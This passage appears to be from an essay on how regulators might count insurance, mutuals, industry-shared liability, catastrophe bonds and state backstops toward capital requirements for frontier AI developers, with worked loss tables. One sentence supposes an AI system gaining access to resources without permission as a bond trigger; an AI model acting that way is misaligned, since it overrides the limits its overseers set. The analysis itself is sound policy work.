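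That count is a poor measure of how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* calls the rollout limited so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would recommend other insurers to its clients.

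Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to developers. The exclusions still affect a developer's capital, because a victim who can't collect from an uninsured business has more reason to sue the developer.

Developers can buy very little insurance. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which would cover 2.5% of the hypothetical company's $2 billion disaster. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that no such cover exists.

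Even an AI insurance policy may not pay for the accident that most worries the authority. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Leung and colleagues found 14 AI policies and endorsements, but they regard their count of covered risks as an upper bound, since a contract may cover less than the insurer's publicity suggests. The authority would have to read each policy before giving the developer credit for it.

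Anthropic warned in its listing documents that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it might be unable to buy some AI liability cover at a reasonable price, or at all, according to the National Law Review. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this is not an estimate of capacity. The Aon executive quoted earlier roughly estimated capacity at $400 million or $500 million for a loss at one company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

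Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. The two views are compatible, because the first is about how much loss insurers could bear at a single company and the second is about how much the whole market could survive. For the next few years, an authority should expect insurance to provide hundreds of millions of dollars for each developer rather than billions.

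### Captives and mutuals

A developer that can't buy insurance can create its own insurer, called a captive. If the developer is the captive's only owner and only customer, the group still bears the whole loss. Trout would bar such pure captives from satisfying an insurance mandate. Funding the captive only moves money within the group, so for capital purposes the authority should count that money once, as the developer's own funds.

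A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. American nuclear utilities founded one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), after the Three Mile Island accident. It pays for decontamination, damage to the plant, and replacement electricity while a reactor is out of service. After large losses, it can demand more money from members, up to about ten times their annual premium.

NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, is only a partial model for AI because it covers the utilities' own losses, while separate insurance covers harm to the public. A utility wants to insure its own reactor whether or not the law requires it, but an AI developer has little reason to join a mutual that covers harm to strangers unless the law makes the developer pay for that harm. Nuclear utilities also mostly served different regions, so they could let one another's engineers inspect their plants without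 losing customers. In an AI mutual, developers would be showing their systems to direct rivals.

Trout favours one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Without competitors, the insurer would not need to relax its standards to win customers. But if it were a mutual, the firms it inspects would also own it, and if they all want to release more powerful models, they may prefer lenient inspectors. The authority could reduce this danger by appointing some of the directors and reading the inspection reports itself.

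The mutual would also start small. If ten developers each paid in $100 million a year, it would take three years to build up $3 billion, assuming no claims.

### Making the other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the rest of the industry should pay the excess. Friedman bases this on the guaranty associations of American states, which charge surviving insurers for the claims of an insolvent one. Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, the size of its models and AI revenue. The authority's capital requirements would be a better basis for dividing the excess. A developer with 20% of the industry's total requirement, excluding the failed firm's, would pay 20% of the excess.

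Developers would gain a reason to watch one another and share safety techniques. Friedman expects them to make safety agreements and perhaps form a mutual, and he suggests an exemption from competition law in case courts object. He concedes that the scheme depends on the underlying liability law, because nobody pays a residual share if the first developer is rarely liable.

A developer may take more risk if its rivals will help pay the claims against it. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others owe nothing until the responsible firm has used up everything it has. But he worries that this could destroy a developer on the verge of an important safety discovery, or pass its staff and technology to a less careful one, so he also considers a fixed dollar trigger, with the responsible firm repaying the others over time. Without repayment, small developers could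 end up paying claims for a trillion-dollar rival.

Guaranty associations spread modest sums over many insurers and usually limit each year's charge to a small percentage of premiums. But there may be only ten frontier developers to share tens of billions, so the authority should check every year that each developer could pay its maximum share.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers also pass part of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting these bonds for AI. A separate company sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets, while the developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

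Because investors put up the money at the start, payment doesn't depend on the developer's share price or a rival's ability to pay. That security is expensive. *AI Frontiers* assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and suggests a coupon of 10–14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, the $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made cover compulsory.

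The contract also has to define what counts as a catastrophe. Paying after a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be quick, but serious damage could occur without that event. Paying when total AI losses across the industry pass a set level avoids arguments over blame but weakens each developer's incentive to be safe.

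AI bonds would suit investors less well than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on world share prices, but an AI catastrophe large enough to trigger the bond would probably also send AI shares down, so investors would lose money on both the bond and their shares. *AI Frontiers* suggests that weak demand for the bonds would signal a higher risk than developers had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors didn't want more exposure to AI.

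### How the United States shares nuclear and terrorism losses

The Price-Anderson Act has divided the cost of nuclear accidents into layers since 1957. At first, private insurers covered up to $60 million per plant and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced the government's layer with payments from the industry. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total for roughly 95 reactors. Accounts written before a 2023 inflation adjustment usually give $13 billion.

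Operators owe nothing above the combined limit, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The law caps each reactor's contribution at about $25 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. An AI scheme with similar instalments would need somebody to lend victims the money in the meantime.

The terrorism programme began in 2002. Trout and colleagues recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which froze major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft until the government stepped in. Under the programme's 2019 renewal, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. In a large certified attack, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to $100 billion of losses a year across the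 market. An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums and $3 billion of losses would bear $1.4 billion, and the government would pay $1.6 billion.

The government doesn't charge for this terrorism cover in advance, although it can recover some of its money later through surcharges on policyholders. Free cover does limited harm here, because the price of insurance doesn't affect how many attacks terrorists plan. But an AI developer controls part of its own risk, so the nuclear approach, in which the industry pays before the state, is the better starting point for AI.

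### Three losses in one scheme

Suppose the authority lets the illustrative developer meet a $5 billion minimum with $3 billion of its own funds, $500 million of commercial insurance, $1 billion from a developers' mutual and $500 million of catastrophe bonds. Nine other developers promise up to $5 billion each for any one event, or $45 billion together. The state pays the part of any loss between $50 billion and $150 billion. The figures in the table apply if the developer has no other money and every policy pays.

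| Who pays | $300 million loss | $8 billion loss | $200 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own funds | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Commercial insurance | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developers' mutual | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Nine other developers | $0 | $3 billion | $45 billion |
| The state | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
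| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $50 billion |

The developer covers the small loss by itself and keeps $2.7 billion of its own funds. After the $8 billion loss it has nothing left, and its rivals owe about $330 million each on average. After the $200 billion loss, victims receive 75 cents for each dollar of harm. If the state had set no limit, taxpayers would have paid $150 billion. The authority should publish the limit in advance, because a government that had not done so would come under heavy pressure to pay everything.

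The scheme works much less well when one flaw affects several developers. Suppose all ten developers use the same faulty safety technique, and five of them cause $20 billion of damage each. If these accidents happened decades apart, private money would cover every one. If they happen at the same time, the damage totals $100 billion. The five developers' own funds, commercial insurance and bonds provide $20 billion. The mutual has only $3 billion to meet $5 billion of claims, and the other five developers can contribute at most $25 billion. Private money therefore covers $48 billion. The state pays the $50 billion above its threshold, and the mutual's $2 billion shortfall goes unpaid.

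The accident could also cause the other developers to fail. Each would owe $5 billion just as investors were selling AI shares, and paying it could use up all the capital it held against its own accidents. The authority must not count the same $5 billion towards both obligations, so a developer that promises $5 billion to the pool and needs $5 billion for itself should be able to find $10 billion.

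A state backstop might encourage developers to take more risk, which insurers call moral hazard. The owners of a judgment-proof firm already ignore losses above what the firm can pay, so compensating victims above that point doesn't make the owners less careful, but rescuing the company does. The state should therefore pay victims directly and let shareholders lose their investment first. A backstop may still lead others, such as lenders or rival developers, to press less for safer behaviour.

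Charging the developer a fee for the backstop would help, but nobody can calculate the right one. The state's layer would cost an average of about $1.2 million a year at the illustrative developer's tail index of 1.5, but about $110 million a year if the tail were heavier, with an index of 1. A fee near the lower figure would then cover only about 1% of the average cost. The state could set the fee cautiously and also recover part of any payment from the industry afterwards, as it can in the terrorism programme.

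### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of AI insurance argue that insurers will insist on safer practices because they pay for accidents. Trout and colleagues point to several cases. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and their inspectors helped to cut workplace injuries, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machines and laws also changed over those years, so the fall in injuries doesn't show how much insurers contributed.

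In his December 2025 legal study, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Insurers can counter moral hazard by inspecting the firm, charging more for risky behaviour, making it pay part of each loss, or refusing to insure it. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the reduced care causes. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information and tick boxes. Trout accepts that the effect depends on the risk, the customer, the insurer and market structure.

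Trout sees considerable potential for insurance among frontier developers, but doesn't expect the market to realise it without a well-designed mandate. He considers a broad requirement to buy ordinary liability insurance the worse option. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the study. His analysis gives good reasons to expect insurance to help under the right conditions, but it is not evidence that insurers have made any frontier model safer.

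A recent simulation also leaves the question open. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 businesses over 300 days, with a language model making their decisions. With insurance available, 84% of them ended up using AI, compared with 75% without it, and an average of 1.3 went bankrupt instead of 4.3. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, so insurance could not make any business more or less careful. If more businesses use AI and each use is as dangerous as before, total harm goes up.

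Small insurance policies give developers little reason to change. *AI Frontiers* proposes tying each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating. If five developers share $500 million of bonds equally, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year for each. By comparison, the $3.8 billion capital add-on in the earlier review cost about $300 million a year.

Insurance can discourage people from reporting problems. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might refuse to cover directors over a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the September accord. Directors would then take such reports more seriously, but would also have reason to prefer that nobody wrote them down. A contract could avoid this by keeping cover in place when the company reports a problem promptly and acts on it.

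### A dollar of capital and a dollar of insurance

Insurance is cheaper than capital when the insurer can use the same money to back many unrelated risks. Suppose twenty firms each want $500 million of protection against a disaster with a 2% chance a year. If their disasters are independent, an insurer with $1.5 billion can pay three claims at once, and it would face more than three less than once in 1,000 years. If capital costs an extra 8% a year, the yearly cost of each firm's protection is:

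| Source of $500 million | Financing cost | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own capital | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Insurance, unrelated disasters | $6 million | $10 million | $16 million plus running costs |
| Insurance, one fault hits all twenty | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million plus running costs |
| Catastrophe bond | included in the coupon | included in the coupon | $50–70 million |

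The saving disappears when all the firms depend on the same model, because the insurer then has to hold enough to pay every claim. Insurance should therefore be good value for accidents confined to one developer and poor value for failures that spread across the industry.

Capital also usually pays out faster than insurance. The developer can spend its own cash on the day of the accident, whereas an insurer may investigate the cause, argue over the definition of AI or wait for a court. The authority could give full credit only to policies that require the insurer to pay an agreed share of a claim within, say, 30 days and settle disputes later. Victims would also want the right to claim directly from the insurer, so that the developer's other creditors couldn't take the money first.

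The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's safety spending. In the earlier example, where the chance of disaster is $1 million divided by yearly safety spending, a developer with $5 billion to lose spends about $71 million on safety and has a 1.4% chance of a disaster. If it insures $2 billion of that for a flat premium, it has only $3 billion to lose, so it spends $55 million and the chance rises to 1.8%. Until insurers can observe safety spending and adjust the premium to match, a large part of the requirement should stay in the developer's own funds.

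Policies also expire, usually after a year, and insurers can leave the market when developers need them most, as insurers of terrorism risk did after 11 September. A developer that has met $2 billion of its requirement with insurance may have to replace the full amount in the months after a rival's accident. The authority should count only policies that the insurer can't cancel at short notice, and give less credit to a policy as its end date approaches unless the developer has already renewed it.
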